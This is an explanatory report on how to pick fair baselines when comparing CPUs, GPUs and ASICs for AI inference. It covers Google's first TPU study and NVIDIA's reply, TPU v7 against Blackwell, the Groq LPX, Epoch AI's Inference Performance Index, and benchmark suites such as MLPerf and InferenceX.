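A gain is useful for forecasting if the baseline is the processor that would otherwise do the work. For parallel work that already runs on GPUs, that processor is a GPU, so a CPU is the wrong baseline. Suppose a company wants to serve the 70-billion-parameter model to the public at 20 tokens a second per user, the speed used in SemiAnalysis' test of the B200 and TPU v7. The EPYC can't exceed 8.8 tokens a second, even with one user and perfect software, and larger batches would not raise each user's speed. The company could spread the model over several CPUs, but it would be paying for all of them to do what one GPU does easily.

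If a new accelerator ran the model twice as fast as the GPU, it would be 26 to 90 times as fast as the CPU. The company would still gain only a factor of two, because it would not have used the CPU anyway.

A CPU can be a sensible baseline for a small model. With one billion 8-bit weights, the EPYC could produce about 600 tokens a second for one user, far faster than anyone reads. Someone who already owns the server and handles only a few requests at a time might reasonably run the model on it, so the benefit of buying a GPU would be its improvement over the CPU. A chip meant to speed up the 20 seconds of tool use in the agent example should also be measured against CPUs, because web searches and database queries run on them.

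*Why EPYC 9175F's 512MB L3 Cache Accelerates MoE Inference*, an unsigned blog post, considers a harder test: running Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights, on a CPU. It puts the cost of a CPU server with enough memory at about $15,000, compared with $150,000 to $200,000 for the four H200 GPUs that the model's developer recommends. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 32 billion of its weights for each token. At 4 bits those weights take up 16 gigabytes, so a CPU with the EPYC 9965's memory bandwidth could produce up to 38 tokens a second for one user. Four H200s have about 31 times as much bandwidth for 10 to 13 times the price, so for a single request they are only about two to three times faster per dollar.

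A shared GPU service is the realistic alternative even for most buyers with little work to do, because a CPU server would cost them more. At 38 tokens a second, the CPU server could produce at most 3.3 million tokens a day, and it costs about $14 a day plus electricity if its owner spreads the price over three years. SemiAnalysis' lowest cost for this family of models on the GB300 is $0.06 per million tokens, counting input. Even with eight input tokens for every output token, the same daily output would cost about $2 on a busy GB300 rack, before the provider's profit. The CPU is the right baseline only for buyers who must keep the model on their own machines, perhaps for confidentiality, and who don't have enough requests to keep GPUs busy.

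### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Another way to handle the effect of workload is to build a particular workload into the measure. Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to do this. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by memory and chip-to-chip links as well as operations per second.

A comparison of two NVIDIA systems shows why such an index could be useful. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* reports results from a test that replays real coding-agent sessions. At 72 tokens a second per user, each GPU in the GB300 rack produced 19,064 tokens a second, 4.7 times the 4,015 from each B200, although the two chips' Total Processing Performance differs by only 50%.

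Epoch AI's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs agents. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, each modeled request has 262,000 cached tokens and adds about 1,000 new ones. The estimate depends on a chip's peak operations, its support for short number formats, the size and speed of its memory, and the speed of its links to other chips.

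With so much text in the cache, memory becomes far more important than arithmetic. In Llama 3.3 70B, a request with 262,000 tokens would fill 43 gigabytes of cache at 8 bits. A GPU in the GB200 rack has 186 gigabytes of memory, so after loading the weights it would have room for two such requests. An H100, with 80 gigabytes, would have no room for even one, so an operator would have to split the model among several chips. Many newer models store much less per token, but the number of users a chip can serve still depends heavily on memory.

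Some evidence suggests that the workload is realistic for agents. Artificial Analysis reports that coding agents routinely work with more than 100,000 tokens of context, and in SemiAnalysis' replayed sessions, most of each request comes from the cache. But 262,000 tokens is long even compared with the requests in Epoch AI's earlier analysis of a possible shortage of computing capacity, which had 8,000, 25,000 and 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. For short chats, or summaries of documents that are not already cached, prefill makes up more of the work and peak operations matter more, so the index could overstate the advantage of a chip with better memory.

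Epoch AI compared the index with measured results on Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion weights. The GB300 delivered about half the throughput that the index predicted. According to the iXBT article, the index leaves out how mature a chip's software is and how efficient individual models are, either of which could explain a shortfall.

When chips fall short of their predicted throughput, the gain between them changes only if they fall short by different proportions. If every chip delivers half of its predicted throughput, the ratios between them are still correct. But if the newer chip delivers half and the older one delivers 80%, because engineers have had years to improve its software, a predicted gain of 4 becomes an actual gain of 2.5. One result for the GB300 isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth, so the index is better evidence of what the hardware could do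 than of what users receive.

The same uncertainty affects Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year. The estimate's 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies have sold. It does not cover the possibility that the workload is wrong or that some chips fall further short of their predicted speed than others.

### Batch size and the Groq 3 LPX

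The Groq 3 LPX shows how batch size can decide a comparison between accelerators. NVIDIA developed the system with technology from the chip start-up Groq, and each rack contains 256 chips designed for fast decode. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis tested it on the model Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context. The LPX produced 3,431 tokens a second and the next-fastest public service produced 870, so the LPX appeared about four times faster.

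However, Artificial Analysis sent its 50 requests to a private LPX service one after another, so the system processed only one at a time, while the public services were also handling other customers' requests. If the 870-token service had only four users at that speed, its total output would have been 3,480 tokens a second, slightly more than the LPX's. The test shows that an LPX can answer a single user very quickly, but not how many tokens the rack can produce for many users at once or what those tokens would cost.

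This distinction is especially important for the LPX because each chip keeps its data in 500 megabytes of on-chip memory, which is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon. Storing the weights of Gemma 4 31B at 8 bits takes about 62 chips, whereas a single Rubin GPU, NVIDIA's newest, has 288 gigabytes of slower memory and could hold them several times over. A full LPX rack has a memory bandwidth of 40 quadrillion bytes a second and a peak of 315 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, so its roofline corner is at about 8 operations per byte, which it reaches with only four requests.

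The GB200 rack has a total bandwidth of 576 trillion bytes a second and a dense 8-bit peak of 360 quadrillion operations a second. By the roofline model, the LPX rack could be up to 69 times faster on a single request but would be about 12% slower on a very large batch. Which rack is better could therefore depend on the batch size used for the comparison.

The roofline model also omits delays that lower the measured speed. At 40 quadrillion bytes a second, the LPX rack could read all 31 gigabytes of weights in less than a microsecond, but at 3,431 tokens a second it took about 290 microseconds per token. One reason is that the chips have to pass results to each other as they work through the model's layers, and each transfer takes 350 nanoseconds. Speed also depends on the task. NVIDIA reports a median of 4,767 tokens a second for Gemma 4 on a coding benchmark, and its engineers showed 10,996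 in a demonstration on stage.

For a company that already plans to buy Rubin GPUs, the useful comparison is between Rubin alone and Rubin with an LPX rack. NVIDIA proposes this pairing, with the GPUs handling prefill and the LPX helping with decode. NVIDIA reports a three- to fivefold improvement on a model with two trillion weights and 400,000 tokens of cached context. It made the measurement itself, but the baseline is the system the customer would otherwise use.

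## CPUs, GPUs and ASICs as baselines

Any class of chip can be a strong or weak baseline, so knowing which type of processor would otherwise do the work is not enough to settle the comparison. For the same fluid flow simulation, some researchers have reported that a GPU was 114 times faster than a CPU, and others have reported 5 times. The choice of CPU and how carefully researchers program it can account for a difference that large.

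### What a fair comparison holds equal

A gain can be credited to a chip's design only if the chip and its baseline match, or nearly match, in date, manufacturing process, number format, software quality and response-time limit.

The relevant date for each chip is when a buyer could first use it, which may be long after its announcement. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* lists four GPUs that NVIDIA announced between 2014 and 2017. Amazon and Microsoft took between 5 and 25 months to offer them to cloud customers. AI chips double in performance about every year and a half, so a 25-month delay corresponds to a 2.6-fold difference in performance.

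Chipmakers label each manufacturing process with a length in nanometres, and a smaller number usually means a newer process with denser, more efficient transistors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google’s TPU*, moving from 28 to 16 nanometres about doubled the performance per watt of NVIDIA's chips. An ASIC made at 16 nanometres would have the same advantage over a 28-nanometre GPU, regardless of the ASIC's design.

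A comparison should use the same number format on both chips if both can run it. If only one chip supports a short format and the model's answers stay good enough, the format is part of that chip's advantage. If a CPU could run 8-bit arithmetic but has no software for it, the resulting gap shouldn't count as a hardware advantage, because a programmer could close it without new hardware.

Software can matter as much as a new chip manufacturing process. When Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) switched off current software optimisations on an H100 GPU in *The xPU-athalon*, the time per token rose by a factor of up to 2.14. Using that untuned H100 as the baseline could therefore roughly double a new chip's apparent gain.

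The response-time limit affects batch size. A chip that can wait for 64 requests before starting will usually finish more work per second than one that has to start with 16, so both chips need the same limit for a fair comparison.

The corrections a comparison needs depend on the question it is meant to answer. A company choosing what to buy benefits from a newer manufacturing process as much as from a better design, so it has no reason to correct for the process. A forecaster who wants to know how much specialisation contributes does need to correct for it, because GPU makers can move to the same process.

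### CPU baselines

In the late 2000s, many researchers reported that GPUs ran parallel programs 10 to 1,000 times faster than CPUs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) tested these claims in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* using 14 kernels, short programs that each perform one common calculation, such as multiplying matrices, sorting numbers or filtering an image. They compared a four-core Intel Core i7-960 CPU with an NVIDIA GTX280 GPU. They tuned most of the kernels separately for each chip and used the best existing code for the others.

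The GPU was 2.5 times faster on average, which matches the geometric mean of the 14 speed ratios (the 14th root of their product). The ordinary average is higher, at about 3.6, mainly because of one kernel that detects collisions between objects. The GPU ran that kernel 14.9 times faster because it could use circuits built for applying textures to images. The CPU was 1.25 times faster at sorting and 1.9 times faster at a physics calculation whose steps had to wait for one another. On matrix multiplication, the kernel closest to neural-network inference, the GPU was 3.9 times faster.

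Lee and colleagues gave two main reasons why earlier gaps were so much larger. Some researchers had compared a powerful GPU with a CPU designed for laptops, and many had compared optimised GPU code with unoptimised CPU code. For the fluid simulation, for example, an earlier study had found a 114-fold GPU lead, but with optimised code on both sides the lead was 5-fold, close to the 4.7-fold difference in the two chips' memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth should limit the simulation because it does little arithmetic for each byte it reads.

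All the researchers worked at Intel, which sells CPUs. The blogger mrb pointed out that the GTX280 they chose was two years old and two generations behind, while the CPU was recent. A newer GPU would have widened the gap. But the researchers also left out the time to move data to and from the GPU's memory, which favoured the GPU. Neither choice undermines the main finding, that untuned CPU code can exaggerate a gain by a factor of ten or more. The 2.5-fold gap is out of date, though. Based on the specifications of current chips, a GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 rack is about 9.5 to 45 times as fast as a server CPU on large batches, depending on the CPU.

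The gap between a general-purpose chip and an ASIC can be far larger, especially in energy. In *Understanding sources of inefficiency in general-purpose chips*, Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011) compared a general-purpose chip with four processors to an ASIC built to compress high-definition video. The general-purpose chip used 500 times as much energy per frame. They then added features that help many kinds of program, such as instructions that process several numbers at once, which cut the chip's energy use by a factor of 7, to about 70 times the ASIC's. Adding circuits and storage designed for video brought the chip up to the ASIC's speed with no more than three times the ASIC's energy use.

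The work was on video, so the gain of 500 shouldn't be applied to neural networks. But the stages show why "a CPU" is a vague baseline. The same ASIC's gain could be 500, 70 or 3, depending on how much specialised hardware the general-purpose chip already had. Server CPUs now differ in a similar way, since Intel's Xeon 6980P has matrix circuits in every core and AMD's EPYC 9965 does not.

### Google's first TPU

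The best-known comparison of CPUs, GPUs and ASICs is Google's study of its first TPU. The TPU project began after a 2013 projection that Google would need to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Meeting that demand with CPUs would have been very expensive. Google bought GPUs for training and designed an ASIC for inference, aiming for ten times the cost-performance of GPUs. It had the chip in its data centres 15 months later, in 2015.

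*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) measured the TPU on six networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work. Two were multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every output of one layer feeds into every part of the next. Two were LSTMs, which process a sequence, such as a sentence, step by step. The other two were convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across a whole image. The six included a search-ranking system, part of Google Translate and a network from the Go program AlphaGo.

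The baselines were an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and NVIDIA's K80 GPU, both of which Google had in its data centres. The TPU was made on a 28-nanometre process, like the K80, while the Haswell used a newer 22-nanometre process, so the TPU had no advantage from its manufacturing process. The speeds in the table are per die (a single piece of silicon) and account for the time spent by the host server.

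| Network | Share of TPU use in 2016 | K80 relative to CPU | TPU relative to CPU | TPU relative to K80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 61% with MLP1 | 2.5 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| MLP1 | | 0.3 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM0 | 29% with LSTM1 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM1 | | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| CNN0 | 5% with CNN1 | 1.6 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| CNN1 | | 2.7 | 71.0 | 26.3 |
| Average weighted by use | | 1.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 |
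| Geometric mean | | 1.1 | 14.5 | 13.2 |

The study's best-known results, a 29-fold gain in speed over the CPU and a 15-fold gain over the GPU, come from the weighted averages. The gains in performance per watt were 83-fold over the CPU and 29-fold over the GPU, excluding the host server's power. Including it reduces them to 34-fold and 16-fold.

Google was right to weight the average by its own use, because it knew its workload. Another company would have needed different weights. The TPU had 33 times the K80's peak operations per second but only about a fifth of its memory bandwidth, so a company that ran only networks like LSTM1 would have gained almost nothing from replacing K80s with TPUs. On LSTM1, the TPU reached 2.8 trillion operations per second, 3% of its peak.

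The TPU's gain in speed was similar whether the baseline was the CPU or the GPU. By the geometric mean, it was 14.5 times faster than the CPU and 13.2 times faster than the GPU, a K80. The K80 was poorly suited to this work, partly because of the response-time limit, which was 7 milliseconds for the neural network MLP0. With 16 requests in a batch, the K80 took 6.7 milliseconds and handled 13,461 requests a second. With 64, it handled 36,465 a second but took 8.3 milliseconds, which exceeded the limit.

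If the application's developer had accepted a response time of 8.3 milliseconds, the K80 would have been 2.7 times faster, and the TPU's lead on MLP0 would have fallen from about 17 times to between 6 and 8 times. Google had good reason to apply the limit, because it was a real requirement. But a forecaster who uses the 15-fold figure for work without a strict limit, such as labelling stored photographs overnight, probably overstates the gain.

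The results also depend on whether one compares dies or servers. Google's servers held two CPUs, eight K80 dies or four TPUs. A TPU server was therefore about 58 times as fast as a CPU server, which is twice the ratio for single dies, but less than 8 times as fast as a K80 server.

The CPU baseline was weaker than it could have been, because all its results used floating-point arithmetic while the TPU used 8-bit integers. Jouppi and colleagues had written 8-bit CPU software for one network, and it ran about 3.5 times faster. They left it out because the work was substantial and a single exception would have complicated the presentation. They acknowledge that if all six networks had gained as much, the TPU's advantage in performance per watt would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

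Those figures still exclude the host server's power. If it is included, and 8-bit software is again assumed to speed up every network by 3.5 times, the lead is about 10 by the weighted average and 5 by the geometric mean. The same experiment can therefore support a gain of 5 or 83, a difference of about four doublings.

Energy use at part load would reduce the lead further. At 10% load on CNN0, the TPU drew 88% of its full-load power and the CPU drew 56% of its own. Google had designed the TPU too quickly to include many energy-saving features.

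The criticism about number formats applied less to the K80 baseline, because the K80 had no 8-bit arithmetic. Google had turned off the K80's Boost mode, which raises its clock speed. On LSTM1, Boost made the K80 1.4 times faster but used 1.3 times as much power, so performance per watt improved by only about 10%.

### NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA responded within days of the study's publication in April 2017. According to *Nvidia responds to Google TPU benchmarking comparison* (Tyson, 2017), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, pointed out that the company had designed the K80's architecture in 2009 and had never optimised it for deep learning. The P40, an NVIDIA GPU two generations newer, ran inference 26 times faster than the K80. Google had reported that the TPU was 13 times faster than the K80, so NVIDIA concluded that the P40 was twice as fast as the TPU.

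Tom's Hardware attributes the P40's improvement to support for 8-bit arithmetic (probably the main reason), a newer manufacturing process, design changes and better software. But the P40 was rated at 250 watts and the TPU at 75, so even if the P40 was twice as fast, it delivered only about 60% of the TPU's performance per watt.

The 2017 study had already answered part of this objection. The P40 did not exist in early 2015, and its peak speed could not show how much work it would do within Google's response-time limits. *A Domain-Specific Architecture* gave a fuller answer in 2018. NVIDIA had announced the K80 six months before Google deployed the TPU, and the two chips used the same manufacturing process. The P40 did not check its internal memory for errors, so Google could not rely on it in its data centres and had never run the six networks on it. The paper also argued that anyone using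 a newer GPU should compare it with a newer TPU.

Replacing the TPU's memory with the type used in the K80 would have raised its bandwidth more than fivefold and added about 10 watts per chip. The paper's performance model, accurate to within about 10% on the existing chip, predicted that this change would improve performance 3.9-fold by the weighted average, or 3.2-fold after adding time for communication with the host server. The revised chip would have had 68 times the K80's performance per watt and 196 times the CPU's, excluding the host's power.

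How the revised TPU compares with the P40 depends on which average is used. By the geometric mean, which NVIDIA used, the P40 was twice as fast as the original TPU and the revised TPU would have been 1.9 times as fast as the original, so the two would have been about level. By Google's weighted average, the P40 was only 1.7 times as fast as the original TPU, and the revised TPU would have been nearly twice as fast as the P40. Both calculations assume that NVIDIA's 26-fold improvement would have held on Google's networks.

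Google's answer is convincing for the decision it faced in 2015, when it had K80s and could not have bought a P40. NVIDIA's objection matters more for forecasting, because it shows that the 15-fold lead was not a lasting difference between ASICs and GPUs. NVIDIA closed much of the gap in two generations by adopting 8-bit arithmetic and a newer process, and the P40 was still a GPU that could also train networks.

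### TPU v7 against NVIDIA's Blackwell

Nine years later, an independent test of a newer TPU found much smaller differences. Ibarra and colleagues published results in September 2026 for the TPU v7 (Ironwood) and NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 and B300. All three ran Qwen3.5 397B at 8 bits, with the same input and output lengths. Each chip handled both prefill and decode, and none used speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the main model checks them together.

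The TPU's best result came at 20 tokens a second per user, where it produced 5% more tokens per chip than either GPU. Because it also cost less to run, it produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300, at the price that a large AI lab pays for TPUs. Its lead shrank as the required speed rose. At 100 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7 Ironwood* puts the cost per million tokens at $0.181 on the TPU, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300, which gives the TPU 23% more tokens per dollar than the B200. In a comparison by median time to complete a response, the B200 was slightly cheaper than the TPU at around 30 seconds.

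NVIDIA's latest GPU, the B300, was a weaker baseline here than its predecessor, the B200, because it costs more and is no faster at 8 bits. Comparing the TPU with the B300 would therefore have made the TPU look better.

Restricting the test to 8 bits also put NVIDIA's chips at a disadvantage, because they still have a cost advantage at 4 bits. The situation was the reverse in 2015, when the TPU supported the shorter format and the GPU did not. Using the same format for every chip better compares how they do the same arithmetic, but a buyer who can use 4 bits should compare each chip in the best format it supports.

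Ibarra and colleagues also compared the TPU with the GB300 rack, but warned that the comparison was "apples to bananas". The rack split prefill and decode between separate groups of chips, a technique that Google has used internally for years but had not yet fully optimised in its software for outside customers. The rack delivered about 30% more performance per dollar at medium response times, while the TPU was competitive at short and long ones. These results used Google's own cost of running a TPU; an outside lab pays about 17% more, which would raise the rack's lead to about 50%. SemiAnalysis expects the TPU to catch up when Google finishes the software, so the current lead may not reflect the hardware, though it still matters to customers who have to choose before then.

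Software also affected the main test, but it isn't clear which chip benefited overall. The TPU's software for outside users was still in private testing, while NVIDIA's was mature. But engineers had spent hundreds of hours optimising the TPU software for the tested model and others. One change to the order of calculations raised throughput by up to 4.5%, and moving data during computation raised it by 11.3%.

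Google also chose which model to optimise first, and some models suit its chip better than others. The TPU v7 multiplies matrices on a grid of 256 by 256 cells, and any cells that a model's matrices do not fill are wasted. Attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, often uses matrices only 64 or 128 numbers wide. At a width of 128, attention can use at most half of the grid, and at 64 at most a quarter. NVIDIA's GPUs divide the work into smaller blocks and waste much less. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses a width of 64, so a test on that model would probably have been less favourable to the TPU. Ibarra and colleagues consider it rational for Google to begin with models that fit, but the result may not hold for a model chosen at random.

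### Other ASICs and changing batch sizes

TPUs are only one type of ASIC. Golden and colleagues compared eight platforms: NVIDIA's A100 and H100 GPUs, AMD's MI300X GPU, Google's TPU v5e, Intel's Gaudi, and chips from the start-ups Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq. The start-ups' designs differ greatly. A Cerebras CS-3 is a single processor made from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, whereas a Groq chip has 0.23 gigabytes.

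In tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, with few requests at a time, the Cerebras system took 23% as long per token as an H100 (a gain of about 4.4x). Groq took 30% as long (about 3.3x) and SambaNova 49% (about 2.1x), although the researchers measured those two through the companies' online services. All three results would support a claim that ASICs are faster than GPUs.

The ranking changes with larger models and batches. Golden and colleagues could not vary the batch size on every machine, so they used a mathematical model to estimate speed and energy use for Llama 3.1 70B with 128,000 tokens of text. Cerebras offered the best combination of speed and energy use for small batches, but SambaNova, the MI300X, the TPU and the H100 all did better for larger ones. With a 405-billion-weight model, the H100 and MI300X were competitive with Cerebras even at a batch size of one.

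Groq was among the best platforms for decode when the researchers assumed that chips exchanged data instantly, but not when they included realistic delays. Holding the 70-billion-weight model takes from 2 to 576 chips, depending on the platform, and Groq needs a very large number because each chip has little memory. Tests of single operations also leave out the delays between chips. Groq's chip was 14 times faster than an H100 at a small matrix multiplication and 300 times faster at calculating one over a square root, but neither figure is much help in predicting the speed of a large model spread over hundreds of chips.

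These estimates don't meet all the conditions for a fair comparison. The Gaudi was a first-generation chip, the only generation the researchers could rent on Amazon's cloud, although newer ones existed. The performance figures also mix number formats. The H100 is listed at 1,979 trillion operations a second, about twice its standard 16-bit speed, while the TPU v5e is listed at its 16-bit speed of 197 trillion. The TPU reaches 394 trillion at 8 bits, so the prefill estimates probably understate its performance by up to a factor of two. The finding that the best platform depends on batch size and model size is more reliable than any particular ranking.

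The power measurements are more direct because the researchers recorded the electricity that most of the machines used, though for SambaNova they had to use an older model. During decode, NVIDIA's GPUs and the Gaudi drew about 45% to 60% of their rated power, SambaNova and AMD 75% to 80%, and Cerebras 100%. A comparison based on rated power would therefore underestimate the H100's decode efficiency relative to Cerebras by a factor of nearly two.

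Idle power differed even more. NVIDIA's and AMD's GPUs drew 20% of their rated power when idle, the Gaudi 30%, SambaNova 40% and Cerebras 80%. The researchers estimate that a Cerebras system has to be busy 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s. A busy cloud service could reach that level, but if inference servers run at only 20% of capacity on average, as Smith and colleagues assume in their forecast for 2030, the GPUs would probably use less energy, even though the ASIC is more efficient at full load.

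### Why GPUs and ASICs are no longer far apart

*A Domain-Specific Architecture* attributes the lead of Google's 2015 ASIC over the K80 to five features that the K80 lacked. The ASIC had one processor instead of 13, which made response times easier to control, and one large two-dimensional grid of multipliers instead of many small rows. Numbers passed directly from one multiplier to the next, so the chip did not have to keep storing and fetching them. It used 8-bit integers, and it left out circuits that neural networks do not need.

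GPUs soon adopted some of these features. The P40 added 8-bit arithmetic, and in May 2017 NVIDIA announced its Volta generation, whose Tensor Cores multiply 4×4 matrices. In FedScoop's *The Era of AI Computing*, NVIDIA put Volta's peak at 120 trillion operations a second and Google's second TPU at 45 trillion. A GPU with matrix circuits is still programmable, but much of the silicon it uses to run a neural network is now specialised for that purpose.

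ASICs have become more flexible at the same time. The first TPU supported only inference with integers. The TPU v7 can also train models and supports floating-point numbers. It has separate processors for irregular tasks such as looking up scattered data, and it is gaining direct support for PyTorch, which most researchers use to write their models.

TPU and GPU specifications have converged as a result. In 2015, the TPU had 33 times the peak operations per second of a K80 die and half its rated power. According to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*, the TPU v7 and the B200 both perform about 4.5 to 4.6 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second and have 192 gigabytes of memory. The TPU v7 needs about as much power as a Blackwell GPU, according to xpu.pub.

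"ASIC" is therefore no longer a useful label for predicting a gain over a GPU. The TPU v7 resembles a B200 more closely than it resembles a Groq chip, although both the TPU and the Groq chip are ASICs. The type and amount of memory, the number formats and the links between chips are much better guides. (A chip with one model's weights built permanently into its circuits would be a stronger case for treating ASICs as a class apart.)

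The convergence also makes it risky to combine gains from different years. The peak 8-bit speed of Google's TPU v7, an ASIC, is about 41 times that of AMD's EPYC CPU. A GPU in the GB200 rack has 45 times the EPYC's peak, and Google's first TPU was 15 times as fast as a K80 GPU. Multiplying those two gains would make an ASIC about 675 times as fast as a CPU. That figure is far too high because the 15-fold lead came largely from features that the newer GPU already has, and the multiplication counts them twice.

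### A rule for choosing

The baseline should be the best system that the same buyer could have used for the same work on the same date. To find it, an evaluator should compare CPUs, GPUs and ASICs on the measure the buyer cares about, with the same limit on response time. Each candidate should run well-tuned software and use the shortest number format that gives acceptable answers.

Under this rule, Google's best baseline in 2015 was probably a CPU server running 8-bit software, rather than a GPU server. In performance per watt, including the host server, the K80 GPU server was 2.1 times better than a CPU server running floating-point software. A CPU server running 8-bit software would have been about 3.5 times better, if the speedup on one network had held for all six. The TPU's gain over that baseline would have been about 10, which is still large but much smaller than the 83 and 29 in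 the study's conclusion.

For an outside company buying chips in September 2026, the right baseline for the TPU v7 depended on the company's needs. If it needed 8-bit quality and wanted to run prefill and decode on the same chips, the B200 was the right baseline at most speeds. If it could manage a whole rack with separate groups of chips for the two stages, the GB300 rack was stronger at medium response times. If 4 bits were good enough, it should have tested NVIDIA's chips at 4 bits. Google's baseline for its next inference chip, the TPU 8i, is the TPU v7, because Google would otherwise use that chip.

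For an industry-wide forecast, an NVIDIA GPU is usually the best baseline, since NVIDIA supplied about two-thirds of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025. If two baselines are equally realistic, a forecaster should report the gain over each, because an average of the two gains would describe a choice that no buyer faces.

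## What public inference benchmarks can show

Public inference benchmarks run the same models on many systems under common rules. They are useful for comparing recent GPUs on a particular job, but much less useful for tracking CPUs, GPUs and ASICs over many years. Published gains range from 2.5x to about 80x even for the single step from NVIDIA's Hopper generation to the GB300.

### MLPerf Inference

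*MLPerf Inference* is the longest-running of the main suites. It measures how fast a system can process inputs with a trained model. MLCommons, an industry consortium with more than 125 member organisations, released version 6.0 on 1 April 2026 and version 6.1 on 16 September.

In the "closed" division, the rules fix the model, the test questions and the minimum accuracy. One test uses DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its questions cover mathematics, general knowledge and programming (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results*, 2025). To qualify, a system must reach at least 99% of the model's 16-bit score. Entrants can choose the number format, the software and the number of chips. AMD, for example, used quantised weights in v6.1 and has published them with instructions for repeating its tests (Lee, *Posts by Rebecca Lee*, 2026).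 In the "open" division, entrants can change the model itself.

The suite tests most language models in several scenarios. In the offline scenario, the system has all the questions from the start, so only total throughput matters. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random and the system has to meet limits on response time. Some models also have an interactive scenario with tighter limits. These limits can greatly reduce throughput. Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown* lists NVIDIA's best results per GPU for DeepSeek-R1 as 5,842 tokens a second offline and 2,907 in the server scenario.

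Companies run the MLPerf Inference tests on their own systems and submit the results for peer review before MLCommons publishes them. Their employees also help design the tests. *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (MLCommons, 2026) credits a new video-generation test to people at NVIDIA and Krai, and an image-recognition test to people at Dell and AMD. The published numbers are probably accurate, because competitors have a strong motive to find each other's errors, but companies don't have to publish results that make their chips look bad.

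### Benchmarks that imitate real traffic

MLCommons has started a second suite, MLPerf Endpoints, for language models that users reach over a network. The test software sends requests to a web address, and the entrant repeats the run with different numbers of simultaneous requests (concurrency). The results form a curve of total throughput against speed per user. MLCommons (2026) argued that publishing results twice a year was too slow for a market in which major models appear every few weeks, so entrants can now submit at any time.

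Version 1.0 of Endpoints, with results published in November 2026, includes coding agents and agents that carry out business tasks. Workato, a software company that helped write the test, says it has more than 900 sessions and 30,000 turns. NVIDIA (2026) reports that the agents' median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. To check that faster systems still give good answers, the test compares tool calls with reference values, and entrants also run a separate coding test.

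SemiAnalysis runs its own suite, InferenceX, instead of collecting results from companies. *About InferenceX* says that participants in other benchmarks often submit software built for the benchmark, which doesn't reflect real performance. InferenceX uses publicly available software, and SemiAnalysis repeats the measurements daily. Its older tests use fixed lengths, such as 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The newer AgentX test replays sessions that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, agreed to share. According to *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the published data leaves out the prompts and code but includes each request's length, timing and amount of reused earlier text.

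Artificial Analysis launched a similar test, AgentPerf, in June 2026. Its agents fix problems in public code repositories, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens. Chipmakers can submit settings for their own systems, but Artificial Analysis runs the test itself and keeps the full set of sessions private so that nobody can tune a system to them. According to the *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the test replaces each tool call with a delay, typically about a second, so a faster CPU for running tools would not improve a system's score.

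AgentPerf originally counted how many agents a system could serve at a required speed. It now reports throughput per accelerator, per megawatt and per dollar of rental cost, each at a range of speeds. Unlike many older tests, it allows the methods that commercial services use to save work, including reuse of cached text, speculative decoding, and separate machines for prefill and decode.

### Why there is no long series across processor types

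None of these suites has a single test that CPUs, GPUs and ASICs have all run every year for a decade, which is what a forecaster would ideally have.

One obstacle is that the tests change to keep up with the models people use. For years, the most popular MLPerf test was ResNet-50, which labels photographs. Meta's Llama 2 70B overtook it in v5.0, released in April 2025 (AIwire, *MLPerf v5.0 Reflects the Shift Toward Reasoning in AI Inference*, 2025). MLPerf added DeepSeek-R1 in September 2025 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in April 2026. SemiAnalysis has moved its fixed-length test into "maintenance mode" in favour of AgentX.

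Results from an old test and a new one can be joined into one series if some chip has run both, but the series is reliable only if chips compare similarly on each test, and often they don't. NVIDIA's figures put the GB300's lead over the H200 at up to 40-fold on InferenceX's fixed-length test and up to 15-fold on one AgentX model. Switching from the first test to the second would erase most of the GB300's apparent progress, even though the hardware hadn't changed.

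Missing entries are another obstacle. Google entered its TPU v6e in MLPerf Inference v5.0, but it entered no TPU in v5.1 and did not enter the TPU v7 in v6.0, according to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. It did enter a cluster of 8,192 TPU v7s in MLPerf's training benchmark in November 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. NVIDIA was the only chipmaker with results for every model in Inference v6.0. AMD skipped DeepSeek-R1 in that round but said it would submit results later, and it did so in v6.1 (Mathews, 2026, *Posts by Neha Mathews*).

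If companies choose the tests on which their chips do best, an average over their published results will overstate the chips' performance. But a missing result is only weak evidence of a poor chip. The TPU v7 was competitive with NVIDIA's GPUs in SemiAnalysis' September test, five months after Google had left it out of MLPerf. Google may have left it out for reasons other than performance, such as the engineering time an entry takes.

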